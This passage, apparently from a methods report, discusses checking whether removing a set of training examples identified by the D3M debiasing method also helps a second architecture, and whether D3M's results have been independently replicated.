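Testing whether removing the same examples also helps a second architecture would take few additional runs. The debugger would train that architecture on the full data, on the data without the removal set, and on the data without a random sample of the same size. If removing the set helped the first architecture much more than the second, the set would be a poor basis for cleaning a dataset that other people will use.

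There seems to be no published independent replication of D3M's main results, though one may exist. *FairNet* (2025) lists D3M as a baseline and describes it as often needing no group labels to select examples, which fits Auto-D3M better. A baseline result counts as a replication only if the researchers ran the method themselves, and papers in this field often copy baseline figures from earlier work, as Luo and colleagues did. A proper replication would recompute the scores with new networks, repeat the retraining over several seeds, and report results for every attribute group alongside both random controls.
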